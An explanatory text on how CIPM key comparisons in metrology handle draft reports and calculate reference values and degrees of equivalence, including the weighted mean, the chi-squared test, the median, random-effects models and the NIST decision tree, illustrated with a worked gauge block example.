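The pilot is normally a participant too, and it sees the other results before anyone else does. If the pilot had the faulty barometer, it would notice that its own value differed from the rest and could look for the cause before writing Draft A. CIPM does not require the pilot to deposit its result with a third party before seeing the others. Some committees provide partial safeguards. In length metrology, the pilot's first measurement usually counts towards the reference value, and its later ones serve only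 as stability checks. In electricity and magnetism, a support group that normally includes three experts from other participants reviews the first version of Draft A. For some bilateral comparisons, CCEM has both institutes send their results to a working-group chair. The Consultative Committee for Ionizing Radiation (CCRI) notes in *An Interpretation of CIPM MRA-G-11* (2023) that the pilot may ask a third party to receive the results, but does not require this.

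Blind reporting also does not stop an institute from overstating its uncertainty at the outset. If PTB had submitted an uncertainty of 0.060 mg instead of 0.030 mg, its error would have passed unnoticed. The length committee therefore investigates when an institute's uncertainty in a comparison is much larger than the one it publishes for customers. There can be good reasons for the difference, such as a damaged object or an unusual procedure, and Lewis and Coveney ask the institute to explain. This check does not apply to an institute without a published claim, although a large uncertainty would limit what that institute could claim later.

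Participants must agree unanimously on Draft A, so any of them can block it, and the institute with the worst result has the most reason to. None can block it indefinitely, because CIPM decides disputes that neither the participants nor the committees can resolve. The mass committee (CCM) sets out a more detailed procedure in its *Guidelines for approval and publication of the final reports* (2022). The working group that organised the comparison sends its advice to the committee's strategy group. If the participants still disagree, the committee's president decides, and may consult statisticians and other experts. The matter goes to CIPM only if it affects other committees. In all these cases the report must describe the unresolved points and how the decision was made.

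### How long reports take

The process is meant to take about a year. The mass committee allows six months for Draft A, two months for comments and six weeks for each of two approvals, or about 11 months if nobody raises a problem. An earlier draft of the photometry rules, CCPR (2011), set a schedule of 13 months from the last measurement to publication.

Real comparisons often take longer. KRISS got its gauge blocks back in October 2021, but the report is dated 2026, more than four years later. One gas comparison took 31 months from the start of technical work, which CCQM describes as swift and uses as a target. CIPM wants results ready for the committee's next meeting, normally within three years, but CCRI considers this limit difficult to enforce. In 2009, several institutes complained to the length committee about slow reports. COOMET, the Euro-Asian regional organisation, lists a position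 paper on how to complete long-lasting comparisons among its *Important documents*.

Delay matters because the degrees of equivalence are confidential until the end. PTB would learn of a fault in its barometer as soon as it read Draft A, and could repair the barometer and warn its customers. The regulator in Brazil might not see the result for years, by which time PTB might have replaced the equipment and the staff who used it.

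## Calculating the reference value when results agree

In Draft A, the pilot proposes a reference value, officially called the key comparison reference value (KCRV). It gives the participants a common baseline, so the results of twenty institutes can be compared using 20 deviations from a single value instead of 190 pairwise differences. Regional comparisons also need a worldwide value to link to.

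### Three possible sources

In most key comparisons the reference value comes from the participants' own results, so it also contains any error that they all share.

The reference value can also be set independently of the participants' results. In the Zener comparisons, BIPM uses its own value, so a participant's mistake cannot affect it. An error at BIPM would change every institute's deviation by the same amount, but the differences between institutes would stay correct as long as the error was constant.

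Finally, a committee can decide that no reference value is appropriate. CIPM allowed this in exceptional cases, for technical reasons, and the report then gives only the differences between pairs of institutes. The participants in CCT-K3, a comparison of the Consultative Committee for Thermometry, chose this course (CCT, 2026). A reference value can also be missing for only part of a comparison. The acoustics committee's *Report of the 3rd meeting* (CCAUV, 2003) describes a comparison in which twelve laboratories calibrated two accelerometers, which convert vibration into an electrical signal, from 40 Hz to 5 kHz. The pilot laboratory calculated the reference value by five methods. For one accelerometer the results agreed to within 0.1 % over the whole range, but for the other only up to 2 kHz. The participants agreed to leave out the reference value above 2 kHz.

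### The weighted mean

Suppose four institutes measure the same gauge block and report its deviation from nominal length in nanometres. A finds 10 and B finds 12, each with a standard uncertainty of 2. C finds 9 and D finds 14, each with a standard uncertainty of 4. (These numbers are invented.) The simple mean, 11.25, treats C's result as if it were as good as A's. A better average gives each result xᵢ a weight wᵢ that reflects its uncertainty uᵢ, with weights that add up to 1:

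y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_N x_N

If the institutes' errors are independent, the variance of this average (the square of its standard uncertainty) is

u²(y) = w₁²u₁² + w₂²u₂² + … + w_N²u_N²

The best weights make this variance as small as possible. Moving a tiny amount of weight δ from B to A changes the variance by about 2δ(w_A u_A² − w_B u_B²). If the bracket were positive, moving weight the other way would reduce the variance, so at the minimum the bracket must be zero. The same argument applies to every pair, so wᵢuᵢ² is the same for all institutes, and each weight is proportional to 1/uᵢ². Dividing by the sum makes the weights add up to 1:

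y = (x₁/u₁² + … + x_N/u_N²) / (1/u₁² + … + 1/u_N²)

Putting these weights back into the variance gives

1/u²(y) = 1/u₁² + … + 1/u_N²

A's uncertainty is half of C's, so A gets four times C's weight. A and B each get 40 % of the total weight and C and D each get 10 %, so the weighted mean is 4.0 + 4.8 + 0.9 + 1.4 = 11.1 nm. Its standard uncertainty is 1/√0.625 = 1.26 nm, compared with 1.58 nm for the simple mean. Including C and D reduces the uncertainty slightly, since A and B alone would give 1.41 nm.

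### What the method assumes

Bich, Cox and colleagues (2002), in *Proposed guidelines for the evaluation of key comparison data*, recommended the weighted mean for the simplest case, a single travelling standard that goes once round all the participants. They were members of an advisory group on uncertainties to the Director of BIPM, and they called the method Procedure A. It has three stated conditions:

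- **The travelling standard is stable.** If it drifts, the pilot has to correct the results before averaging them.
- **The results are independent.** Otherwise the variance formula leaves out the errors that institutes have in common, and u(y) comes out too small.
- **Each result has a Gaussian distribution**, the familiar bell curve, with the stated standard uncertainty as its standard deviation. The derivation above does not need this condition, but the consistency test and the 95 % intervals do.

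The method also depends on the laboratories stating realistic uncertainties. The formula for u(y) uses only those uncertainties and ignores how far apart the results are. If A had found 0 nm and B 30 nm, the formula would still give 1.26 nm. Cox and Harris (2004), in *Technical aspects of guidelines for the evaluation of key comparison data*, therefore treat the weighted mean as a model that the pilot should accept only after testing whether it fits the data.

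### The chi-squared test

The test compares the scatter of the results with the scatter that the stated uncertainties predict. The pilot divides each result's distance from the weighted mean by the institute's standard uncertainty, squares the ratio and adds up the squares:

χ² = (x₁ − y)²/u₁² + … + (x_N − y)²/u_N²

| Institute | Result (nm) | u (nm) | Share of weight | Distance from 11.1 | Contribution to χ² |
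|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 40 % | −1.1 | 0.30 |
| B | 12 | 2 | 40 % | 0.9 | 0.20 |
| C | 9 | 4 | 10 % | −2.1 | 0.28 |
| D | 14 | 4 | 10 % | 2.9 | 0.53 |
| Total | | | 100 % | | 1.31 |

If the uncertainties are realistic, each ratio should typically be about 1. The expected total is N − 1, or 3 here, rather than 4, because the mean is calculated from the same data and lies closer to them than the true value usually does. The sum has three degrees of freedom.

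Under Procedure A, the results fail the check if chance alone would produce a larger total less than 5 % of the time. Four institutes give three degrees of freedom, for which the limit is 7.81. Their total is 1.31, which consistent results would exceed about 73 % of the time, so they pass. The pilot therefore takes 11.1 nm as the reference value, with a standard uncertainty of 1.26 nm. If the results had failed, the pilot would have had to investigate and perhaps use another method.

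A set of results can pass this test and still have problems. If all four institutes read 10 nm too high, each result's distance from the mean would be unchanged, and so would the total. If all four doubled their stated uncertainties, the total would fall to 0.33, and Procedure A has no lower limit that would flag overstated uncertainties. CCT points out that a set can pass even though two of its results disagree. If B had reported 16 nm instead of 12 nm, the total would have been 5.5, still within the limit, but A and B would have differed by 6 nm, slightly more than the 5.7 nm expanded uncertainty of their difference.

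### Who may contribute

An institute whose standard was calibrated by another institute inherits that institute's error. Its result reflects how well it measures but adds little independent evidence about the length of the block. Committees therefore look for participants that realise the unit themselves. In the acoustics committee's ultrasound comparison CCAUV.U-K2, the report included only four of the seven original participants, because the other three did not realise the standard at primary level.

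Results can also be partly dependent. Suppose that A and B had the same laboratory calibrate their thermometers, and that this gives them a common error with a standard uncertainty of 1.6 nm, within their total of 2 nm. The weighted mean would then have a standard uncertainty of 1.56 nm, rather than the 1.26 nm calculated by assuming independence. Bich and colleagues warn that their procedures may need modification when results depend on each other, but they do not say how. A simple solution is to use only one result from institutes with shared traceability. If A's result is used and B's is left out, the reference value becomes 10.5 nm with a standard uncertainty of 1.63 nm. This uncertainty is slightly larger than if both results were kept and the shared error correctly accounted for, but the method requires no estimate of how much error they share.

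Under CIPM's 2021 guidelines, a result from an Associate's institute does not contribute to the reference value unless it has significant scientific value for the other participants. An institute that does not contribute can still have its deviation from the reference value published.

### Limiting the influence of a very small uncertainty

Because weights are inversely proportional to the square of the uncertainty, an institute that claims a very small uncertainty can almost determine the reference value by itself. Suppose A claims an uncertainty of 0.5 nm instead of 2 nm. Its share of the weight rises from 40 % to 91 %, and the reference value moves to 10.2 nm, close to A's own result. The results still pass the chi-squared test, with a total of 1.95.

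The photometry committee limits this effect with a cut-off. By default, CCPR averages the uncertainties that are no larger than the median, and the pilot treats any smaller uncertainty as equal to that average when it calculates the weights. Here the uncertainties are 0.5, 2, 4 and 4 nm, with a median of 3 nm. The cut-off is the average of 0.5 and 2, which is 1.25 nm. (In a real photometry comparison the pilot also adds the uncertainty of the transfer to each institute's own, which makes the weights still more equal.)

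The cut-off has a cost if A's claim is justified, and a benefit if it is not:

| | Without cut-off | With cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| A's share of the weight | 91 % | 63 % |
| Reference value (nm) | 10.2 | 10.7 |
| Standard uncertainty if A's 0.5 nm is right (nm) | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Standard uncertainty if A's should be 2 nm (nm) | 1.83 | 1.40 |

Without a cut-off, the report would in the worst case state 0.48 nm when the true figure was 1.83 nm. Participants can agree on a different cut-off, but only before the pilot distributes Draft A. CCT does not prescribe a formula but adopts the same principle. The method should include some form of damping so that no value dominates automatically because its stated uncertainty is much smaller than the others.

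### Filliben's objection

When the acoustics committee discussed the proposed guidelines in October 2002, Filliben, of NIST, spoke strongly against the weighted mean. He feared that institutes would adopt it widely because the guidelines favoured it. Terry Quinn, the Director of BIPM, replied that the document was only guidance and that publishing it would encourage experts to publish research for or against it.

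Some delegates also disagreed with Filliben. At the previous meeting, pilots had calculated their reference values by several methods, including the mean, the median and the weighted mean, and found negligible differences. They had also checked whether the weighted mean was robust and used another method when it was not. Filliben raised the subject again when a German pilot reported an ultrasound comparison that used the weighted mean, with the median as a fallback. The committee kept its earlier consensus to use the weighted mean where possible. CCAUV does not record Filliben's statistical reasons.

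The delegates' evidence is convincing for results that agree. In the gauge block example, the simple mean is 11.25 nm, the median 11 nm and the weighted mean 11.1 nm, and these differences are small compared with an uncertainty of 1.26 nm. The choice of method still affects the uncertainty of the reference value. The weighted mean has an uncertainty of 1.26 nm instead of 1.58 nm only if the institutes judged their own uncertainties well, which the comparison is partly meant to test. The case for the weighted mean is also much weaker when the results disagree.

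Filliben was at least partly right about adoption, since the photometry committee still uses a weighted mean by default, though with the cut-off. By contrast, the thermometry committee (CCT) holds that nobody can choose a suitable method before seeing the data, even though CIPM expects the protocol to describe the method of calculation. Participants who have seen the data, however, may prefer whichever method puts the reference value closest to their own result. As a compromise, Possolo proposes that participants agree beforehand on how to select the method, then select it once the results are in. Under the photometry rules, participants discuss any change of method before Draft A. The pilot may show them summary figures such as the standard deviation of the results, but no plots that could identify an institute.

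### A close approximation, or the best one?

In the 1999 arrangement, CIPM described the reference value as, in most cases, "a close, but not necessarily the best, approximation to the SI value". In the 2021 guidelines, CIPM treats every reference value as a close approximation of the "true value" instead of the "SI value", and no longer warns that it may not be the best approximation.

The thermometry committee finds the last change helpful. Its comparisons have so far used the International Temperature Scale of 1990, a practical scale designed to follow thermodynamic temperature, the SI quantity. Later measurements showed significant differences between the two. A reference value on the 1990 scale can therefore be close to the true value of what the institutes measured but not to the SI value.

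CCT now defines the reference value as the best estimate of the true value that the comparison's measurements can provide. Participants in most of its earlier comparisons claimed less for the reference value. In CCT-K4 they stated that it had no physical meaning and was only a common baseline, and in CCT-K7 they stated that it was clearly not the best possible approximation of the SI value.

The new definition is consistent with the 1999 warning. The weighted mean is the best estimate because, if the assumptions hold, its error is smaller on average than that of any single result. In a particular comparison, one institute's result may still be closer to the true value. For example, if the gauge block's true deviation from nominal were 10 nm, A's result would be exactly right and the reference value would be 1.1 nm too high. A's published deviation of −1.1 nm would then make its result look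 slightly wrong.

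## Calculating the reference value when results disagree

Suppose a fifth institute, E, measures the gauge block and finds 20 nm with a standard uncertainty of 2 nm. The other results are unchanged. A found 10 nm and B found 12 nm, each with an uncertainty of 2 nm, while C found 9 nm and D found 14 nm, each with an uncertainty of 4 nm. The weighted mean rises from 11.1 to 13.64 nm. The chi-squared total rises from 1.31 to 15.45, of which E alone contributes 10.1. The total exceeds the limit of 9.49 for five institutes, so the results fail the consistency test. Consistent results would give a total above 15.45 only about 0.4 % of the time.

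The pilot has already asked E to check for numerical errors, and E has found none. E may be wrong, the other four may share an error, or all five may have understated their uncertainties. If the pilot ignored the failed test and published the weighted mean, it would state an uncertainty of 1.07 nm, smaller than the 1.26 nm from the four consistent results. A would also look wrong, although it agrees with B, C and D, because it lies 3.6 nm below the weighted mean and the expanded uncertainty of that difference is 3.4 nm.

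Metrologists have several remedies, which treat E's result differently:

| Method | Reference value (nm) | Standard uncertainty (nm) | Treatment of E's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted mean, ignoring the failed test | 13.64 | 1.07 | As reliable as E states |
| Median | 12 | 1.7 | One result above the middle |
| Largest consistent subset | 11.1 | 1.26 | Left out |
| Random-effects mean | 13.25 | 2.24 | A sign that all five uncertainties are too small |

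### The median

The 2002 guidelines that recommended the weighted mean as Procedure A also contain a Procedure B, for when the results fail the test and the institutes cannot correct the discrepant ones, or when some results do not have Gaussian distributions. The pilot then uses a more robust estimate, such as the median. The results in order are 9, 10, 12, 14 and 20, so the median is 12. Without E it would be 11, halfway between A and B. E's result would have the same effect if it were 15 or 200, because only its position in the order matters.

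The pilot can find the uncertainty of the median by simulation. A computer draws a random value for each institute from a Gaussian distribution centred on that institute's result, with the institute's stated uncertainty as the standard deviation. It takes the median of the five values and repeats this many thousands of times. The standard deviation of these medians, about 1.7 nm, is the uncertainty of the median.

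CCQM (2013), the chemistry committee's guidance on reference values, gives a formula that needs no simulation. The distances of the five results from the median are 2, 0, 3, 2 and 8 nm, and the median of these distances is 2 nm. Multiplying by 1.483 makes this comparable with a standard deviation and gives 2.97 nm. Multiplying again by √(π/2N), with N = 5, gives 1.7 nm. The two methods agree here partly by chance, since the simulation uses the stated uncertainties and the formula ignores them. With five results, the formula tends to underestimate the variance by about 10 %.

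The median tolerates almost half the results being badly wrong, but not a majority. It also gives C as much influence as A, although C's uncertainty is twice as large. When results are consistent and Gaussian, the median's variance is about one and a half times that of the mean, so it wastes information. In a small comparison, it can also equal one institute's own result. Here it equals B's, so B's deviation is zero.

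The median is robust enough that identifying outliers separately can be unnecessary. In CCQM-K145, a comparison of zinc in bovine liver, the working group excluded six of 25 results and used the median of the rest, 456.2 mg/kg. Possolo, Koepke and colleagues note in *Decision Tree for Key Comparisons* (2021) that the median of all 25 is exactly the same.

### The largest consistent subset

Cox (2007), in *The evaluation of key comparison data*, keeps the weighted mean but restricts it to the largest group of results that passes the chi-squared test. A simple way to find this group is to search in order of size:

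1. Test all N results. If they pass, use their weighted mean.
2. If they fail, form every group of N − 1 results. Calculate each group's weighted mean and chi-squared total, and compare the total with the limit for that number of results.
3. If one group passes, use its weighted mean. If several pass, choose the one with the smallest total.
4. If none passes, try every group of N − 2, and so on.

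For the gauge block, the pilot leaves out one institute at a time:

| Institute left out | Chi-squared total of the other four | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10.8 | 7.81 |
| B | 14.5 | 7.81 |
| C | 14.0 | 7.81 |
| D | 15.4 | 7.81 |
| E | 1.31 | 7.81 |

Only the group without E passes, and the reference value returns to 11.1 nm. Twenty institutes could form more than a million groups, so Cox describes an efficient way to find the right one and applies it to comparisons of length, temperature and ionizing radiation.

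Discarding E's result is the best remedy if E had a faulty instrument and the other four institutes stated realistic uncertainties. However, if A, B, C and D all used the same faulty correction, the method discards the only correct result and attaches a small uncertainty to the wrong value. The algorithm uses only results and uncertainties, so it cannot detect whether the four institutes worked independently.

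With this method, a small change in one result can also cause a much larger change in the reference value. If E had reported 17.8 nm, all five results would have passed, and the reference value would have been their weighted mean, 13.0 nm. If it had reported 17.9 nm, they would have failed, and the reference value would have been 11.1 nm.

Possolo and colleagues reject the method for a more basic reason. They want the committee to choose the contributing results on substantive grounds, such as a departure from the protocol, and to document those grounds in the report. They do not think a result's distance from the others is enough to exclude it, even if a statistical test flags it as an outlier. The chi-squared test can show that the results conflict, but not which institute made the mistake. An institute that had found an error common to all the others would lose its influence on the reference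 value as a result.

An advantage of the method is that the pilot cannot adjust it to favour anyone. E still receives a published deviation of 8.9 nm. A committee that requires substantive grounds for excluding a result would have to keep E's, because nobody has found any in this example, and use a method that can accommodate it.

### Dark uncertainty and the random-effects mean

Dark uncertainty is scatter between institutes beyond what their stated uncertainties explain. A random-effects model attributes it to an extra error at every institute:

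xᵢ = true value + λᵢ + εᵢ

Here εᵢ is the error that institute i's uncertainty budget covers, and λᵢ is the error it missed. The λᵢ average zero and have a common standard deviation τ, the dark uncertainty. Sedransk, Rukhin and Toman (2007), in *Statistics in Metrology*, took this approach from meta-analysis, which combines the results of separate studies, and applied it to key comparisons.

The DerSimonian-Laird procedure, first published in 1986 for clinical trials, estimates τ from the chi-squared total. Let S₁ be the sum of the values 1/uᵢ², and S₂ the sum of their squares. Dark uncertainty raises the expected total from N − 1 to N − 1 + τ²(S₁ − S₂/S₁). Setting the expected total equal to the observed one gives

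τ² = (χ² − (N − 1)) / (S₁ − S₂/S₁) = (15.45 − 4) / 0.652 = 17.6

and τ = 4.2 nm. If the total had been below N − 1, the procedure would have set τ to zero and returned the ordinary weighted mean.

The pilot then adds τ² to every institute's variance. A's standard uncertainty grows from 2 to 4.6 nm and C's from 4 to 5.8 nm. The weights become more equal, at 23 % each for A, B and E and 15 % each for C and D. The new weighted mean is 13.25 nm, and the usual formula gives it a standard uncertainty of 2.24 nm. CCQM's formula, which is based on the observed scatter, gives 2.14 nm.

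This model suits a comparison in which every institute overlooked a source of variation, such as differences between bottles of a chemical sample. It fits less well if one institute made a mistake. A, B, C and D agree with one another, and their results alone would give a dark uncertainty of zero. Adding E's result more than doubles A's effective uncertainty and moves the reference value about 2 nm towards E.

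The random-effects mean is not robust either. If E had reported 40 nm, the random-effects mean would have risen to 17.1 nm, while the median would have stayed at 12 nm and the value from the largest consistent subset at 11.1 nm.

Five results are also too few to estimate τ precisely. To find a 95 % interval, statisticians vary τ and keep the values that make the chi-squared total plausible. For these data the interval runs from about 1.3 to 12 nm, so 4.2 nm is a very rough estimate, and the 2.24 nm calculated from it is also rough.

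### The chemistry committee's guidance

CCQM asks whether a few results are extreme, and whether the rest scatter more than their uncertainties explain. The recommended methods depend on both answers:

| | No extreme results | A few extreme results |
|---|---|---|
| **The rest are consistent** | Weighted mean | A robust estimate, or an average after rejecting outliers |
| **The rest scatter too much** | Random-effects mean, or weighted mean with a larger uncertainty | Random-effects mean after rejecting outliers; with six or fewer results, the median |

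The uncertainty in the lower left cell is larger because it is multiplied by the Birge ratio, the square root of the chi-squared total divided by N − 1. For the five institutes the ratio is √(15.45/4) = 1.97, which raises the uncertainty of the weighted mean from 1.07 to 2.10 nm but leaves the mean at 13.64 nm. This method assumes that every institute understated its uncertainty by the same factor, which CCQM considers unlikely.

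The chi-squared test is only advisory. A total below N − 1 gives no reason to suspect inconsistency, and a total above the 5 % limit is clear evidence of it. In between, the working group must use its judgement. Good agreement in at least three earlier comparisons of similar materials supports treating the results as consistent, while a new substance or measurement method makes that assumption less safe. CCQM notes that a group can rarely rule out hidden scatter completely.

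The reference value for the gauge block depends on how the working group explains the disagreement. If the group regards E as an isolated outlier, it may reject the result, because the guidance allows automatic rejection of up to 20 % of the results at a confidence level of 99 % or higher. E is one of five results, and it lies 8.9 nm from the mean of the others, almost four times the standard uncertainty of that difference. Without E, the reference value would be 11.1 nm. If the group believes that all the institutes overlooked a source of uncertainty, it would use a random-effects mean of about 13.25 nm.

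The CCQM guidance conflicts with the principle of Possolo and colleagues on how to treat extreme results. CCQM reasons that any unexplained extreme result may be a human error and should normally get less weight. It treats automatic rejection as one way of doing this, without implying that the rejected result is wrong. Possolo and colleagues do not accept outright rejection on statistical grounds, but they allow a model to reduce an extreme result's influence gradually.

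CCQM normally advises against calculating a reference value if the results fall into several conflicting clusters, or if there are serious outliers as well as general scatter. The group should instead investigate the cause and, if necessary, repeat the study.

### The NIST decision tree

The decision tree of Possolo and colleagues, who all work at NIST, turns this kind of guidance into a sequence of statistical tests. The committee first decides which institutes may contribute. The pilot then tests whether their results are consistent, and after that whether they look Gaussian. If the results are inconsistent, the pilot also tests whether they are symmetric. The tests lead to one of five methods:

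| Consistent? | Symmetric? | Gaussian? | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Not tested | Yes | DerSimonian-Laird mean |
| Yes | Not tested | No | Weighted median |
| No | Yes | Yes | Random-effects model with Gaussian extra errors |
| No | Yes | No | Random-effects model with Laplace extra errors |
| No | No | Not tested | Random-effects model with skewed extra errors |

The Laplace distribution has heavier tails than the Gaussian and so gives large errors more probability. A result far from the others therefore has less influence on the reference value, and the pilot can keep it. In CCEM.RF-K25.W, a comparison of microwave power sensors, the report excluded two of eight results as statistical outliers and obtained 0.9161 with a standard uncertainty of 0.0027. With all eight results, the decision tree leads to the Laplace model, which gives a similar value, 0.9156, but nearly doubles the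 uncertainty to 0.0052.

Results that are all wrong in the same direction are harder to deal with. In a comparison of lead in wine, CCQM-K30.1, the report used only results from the five laboratories that had applied isotope dilution mass spectrometry, whose median was 12.12 ng/g. Possolo and colleagues applied the skewed model to all ten results and got 11.88 ng/g, which was lower because several of the other laboratories had low values. They mention that incomplete extraction of a metal from a sample can cause this kind of skew. If that happened here, the higher value would be nearer the truth, since the model assumes that the extra errors average zero. The choice of which results to include, which the tree does not address, can therefore matter more than the choice of model.

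The tests are also weak when there are few participants. In a comparison of tin in tomato paste, four results passed the consistency test comfortably, yet the data were compatible with a dark uncertainty from zero to 8.8 mg/kg, the upper end being about eight times the typical stated uncertainty. The tree therefore uses the DerSimonian-Laird mean even when the results pass, so that the calculation can still include some dark uncertainty.

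The gauge block data fail the consistency test, but five results are too few for the other two tests to reject symmetry or a Gaussian shape at the 5 % level. The tree therefore leads to the Gaussian random-effects model, whose reference value would be close to 13.25 nm. An expert might well conclude that E is a lone outlier and prefer the Laplace model. Possolo and colleagues regard the tree as a guide and leave the final choice to the scientists who run the comparison. They also warn that the tests may be unreliable with fewer than about five participants.

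### Choosing the method before or after the results

CIPM expects the protocol to name the method before anyone has measured, and the gauge block example shows why. With the largest consistent subset, E's deviation is 8.9 nm and its expanded uncertainty is 4.7 nm, so E clearly disagrees with the reference value. With the random-effects mean, the deviation is 6.75 nm and its expanded uncertainty is about 8 nm, so E appears to agree. If the method were chosen after the measurements, E would have a reason to argue for the random-effects mean.

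Härtig and Kniel (2012), in *Valuable advices on comparison rules for unambiguous evaluation of measurement results*, report from their experience at PTB that freedom to choose the method leads to long discussions, because participants want a procedure that gives them a favourable result. In their example of six gear measurements, the simple mean is −1.1 µm, the median −1.5 µm and the weighted mean −2.1 µm. One institute reported −2.0 µm with an expanded uncertainty of 0.5 µm, which is 0.1 µm from the weighted mean but 0.9 µm from the simple mean. Härtig and Kniel want BIPM to set a single procedure. For gears they propose the weighted mean with no removal of outliers. They would let participants withdraw their results voluntarily, which CIPM's rules do not allow.

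A task group on statistical methods also supported the thermometry committee's opposite view, that the choice has to wait for the data. The JCRB called for the group in September 2020. Its ten members came from all six regions, and Possolo, who led it, explained its recommendations in April 2021. The group argued that good statistical practice takes account of the data when choosing a model, so it proposed a compromise in which the protocol would fix only the selection rule. The selected method would have to cover drift and dark uncertainty, among other problems. The proposal would also have barred committees from excluding a result merely because it looked like an outlier.

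The gauge block example shows both risks. A protocol that prescribed only the weighted mean would give 13.64 nm with an uncertainty of 1.07 nm, which the data contradict. If the participants could choose any method after the comparison, they could negotiate over a range of more than 2 nm. But a protocol can also prescribe a fallback, such as the weighted mean if the results pass the chi-squared test and the median if they fail. Because this is already a rule for selecting a method, the two sides are closer than they seem.

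The task group's approach protects against favouritism only if the selection rule is specific. The decision tree still lets the scientists choose the level of each test and override a test result they consider unimportant. A protocol could fix those levels too, and the participants could settle any remaining questions before they learn whose result is whose, as the photometry committee's rules already allow. These precautions would remove most of the opportunity for bargaining while still letting the participants use the data to rule out a bad model. They seem better than a single fixed formula, especially in a field where results often disagree.

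CIPM does not appear to have adopted the task group's wording, and under its guidelines the protocol should still specify the method itself. According to Possolo, however, the chemistry committee's working group on inorganic analysis had already decided to agree on a selection procedure first and choose the method later, and the thermometry committee's working group had decided the same for a comparison of the triple point of water. A manual for the inorganic group's version of the decision tree, available from BIPM (2022), applies it to an earlier comparison, CCQM-K25. NIST offers the tree as a web application that calculates the reference value and the degrees of equivalence, and reports in an article about it that it has been used in key comparisons in chemistry and temperature.

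These groups may not need a change in CIPM's rules. The existing guidelines let the pilot use whichever method it considers most appropriate, "normally that proposed in the protocol", as long as the participants and the committee confirm the choice.

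## Degrees of equivalence and the argument over what they mean

Once the pilot has a reference value, it can calculate each institute's degree of equivalence. If institute i reported xᵢ and the reference value is y, the deviation and its expanded uncertainty are

dᵢ = xᵢ − y and Uᵢ = 2u(dᵢ)

Metrologists call this the unilateral degree of equivalence because it concerns one institute, whereas a pairwise degree of equivalence compares two. In its 2021 guidelines, CIPM treats the factor of 2 as a practical approximation. Possolo argues that the factor should depend on how much data the uncertainty is based on. With 8 degrees of freedom, for example, it would be 2.3.

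If the absolute value of the deviation is smaller than U, the institute's result is consistent with the reference value. A report can show this on a graph of equivalence, where each deviation is a point with a bar extending U above and below it. A result is discrepant if its bar does not reach the zero line.

### How contributing changes the uncertainty

In the gauge block example, A found 10 nm, B 12 nm and E 20 nm, each with a standard uncertainty of 2 nm. C found 9 nm and D 14 nm, each with a standard uncertainty of 4 nm. The largest consistent subset (A, B, C and D) gave a reference value of 11.1 nm with a standard uncertainty of 1.26 nm (a variance of 1.6 nm²).

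E did not contribute to this reference value, so their errors are independent and the variances add. The variance of E's deviation is 4 + 1.6 = 5.6 nm², which gives U = 4.7 nm.

A's result makes up 40 % of the reference value. If A read 1 nm too high, the reference value would be 0.4 nm too high as well, and A's deviation would be wrong by only 0.6 nm. Written in terms of the four results, the deviation is

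d_A = 0.6x_A − 0.4x_B − 0.1x_C − 0.1x_D

and its variance is 0.36 × 4 + 0.16 × 4 + 0.01 × 16 + 0.01 × 16 = 2.4 nm². This is the variance of A's result minus the variance of the reference value, 4 − 1.6. The general rule for the variance of a difference shows why:

u²(dᵢ) = uᵢ² + u²(y) − 2 cov(xᵢ, y)

The covariance measures how far two quantities share the same error. With independent results, xᵢ and y share only the part of y that comes from institute i, so the covariance is wᵢuᵢ². In the weighted mean, wᵢ equals u²(y)/uᵢ², which makes the covariance equal to u²(y). Therefore

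- u²(dᵢ) = uᵢ² − u²(y) for an institute that contributed, and
- u²(dᵢ) = uᵢ² + u²(y) for one that did not.

If the pilot added the variances for A by mistake, U would be 4.7 nm instead of 3.1 nm, and A could deviate by 4 nm without anyone noticing a discrepancy.

The subtraction rule holds only for the weighted mean. With a simple mean of N results, the covariance between a result and the mean is uᵢ²/N, and the variance of the deviation is (1 − 2/N)uᵢ² + u²(y). For a median, the pilot can simulate the results many times and calculate the median and the deviations from it for each simulated set.

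### One measurement, different verdicts

The table gives the degrees of equivalence in nanometres for two reference values, the subset's 11.1 nm and the weighted mean of all five results, 13.64 nm:

| Institute | d from 11.1 | U | d from 13.64 | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.1 | 3.1 | −3.64 | 3.38 |
| B | 0.9 | 3.1 | −1.64 | 3.38 |
| C | −2.1 | 7.6 | −4.64 | 7.71 |
| D | 2.9 | 7.6 | 0.36 | 7.71 |
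| E | 8.9 | 4.7 | 6.36 | 3.38 |

Only laboratory E is discrepant relative to the subset's value. Laboratory A is also discrepant relative to the mean of all five, although its measurement has not changed. No laboratory is discrepant relative to the random-effects mean of 13.25 nm.

The failed consistency test counts against 13.64 nm, but the other two reference values both have serious defenders and lead to different conclusions about E. To interpret a degree of equivalence, a reader therefore needs to know how the pilot obtained the reference value and which institutes contributed to it.

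### Agreement between pairs

The regulator in Brazil who holds a certificate from PTB may care less about a reference value than about how PTB compares with INMETRO. In the 1999 arrangement, CIPM defined the pairwise degree of equivalence as the difference between two institutes' deviations, with its expanded uncertainty. The reference value cancels in the subtraction:

dᵢⱼ = (xᵢ − y) − (xⱼ − y) = xᵢ − xⱼ

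For independent results, the uncertainty is Uᵢⱼ = 2√(uᵢ² + uⱼ²). The five institutes form ten pairs:

| Pair | Difference (nm) | U (nm) | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | −2 | 5.7 | Yes |
| A and C | 1 | 8.9 | Yes |
| A and D | −4 | 8.9 | Yes |
| A and E | −10 | 5.7 | No |
| B and C | 3 | 8.9 | Yes |
| B and D | −2 | 8.9 | Yes |
| B and E | −8 | 5.7 | No |
| C and D | −5 | 11.3 | Yes |
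| C and E | −11 | 8.9 | No |
| D and E | −6 | 8.9 | Yes |

D agrees with both A and E, but A and E disagree with each other. Agreement in this sense, unlike equality, is not transitive. D's uncertainty is large enough to cover its difference from each of the others, while the uncertainties of A and E are too small to account for the 10 nm gap between them. A regulator who accepted E's certificates because E agrees with D, and D agrees with A, would be wrongly assuming that E agrees with A.

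The same thing can happen with unilateral degrees. Two institutes can each be consistent with the reference value, one above it and one below, and still disagree with each other.

### Whether to publish the pairwise values

CIPM intended pairwise degrees of equivalence to be public, and the 1999 text lists them among the results that the database should contain for each key comparison. The 2021 guidelines cover only unilateral degrees. According to Possolo, a draft from November 2020 still mentioned the pairwise ones. His task group proposed restoring them and letting each Consultative Committee decide whether to include them. CCRI considers the differences between the 2021 guidelines and the older document relatively minor, and does not discuss pairwise degrees.

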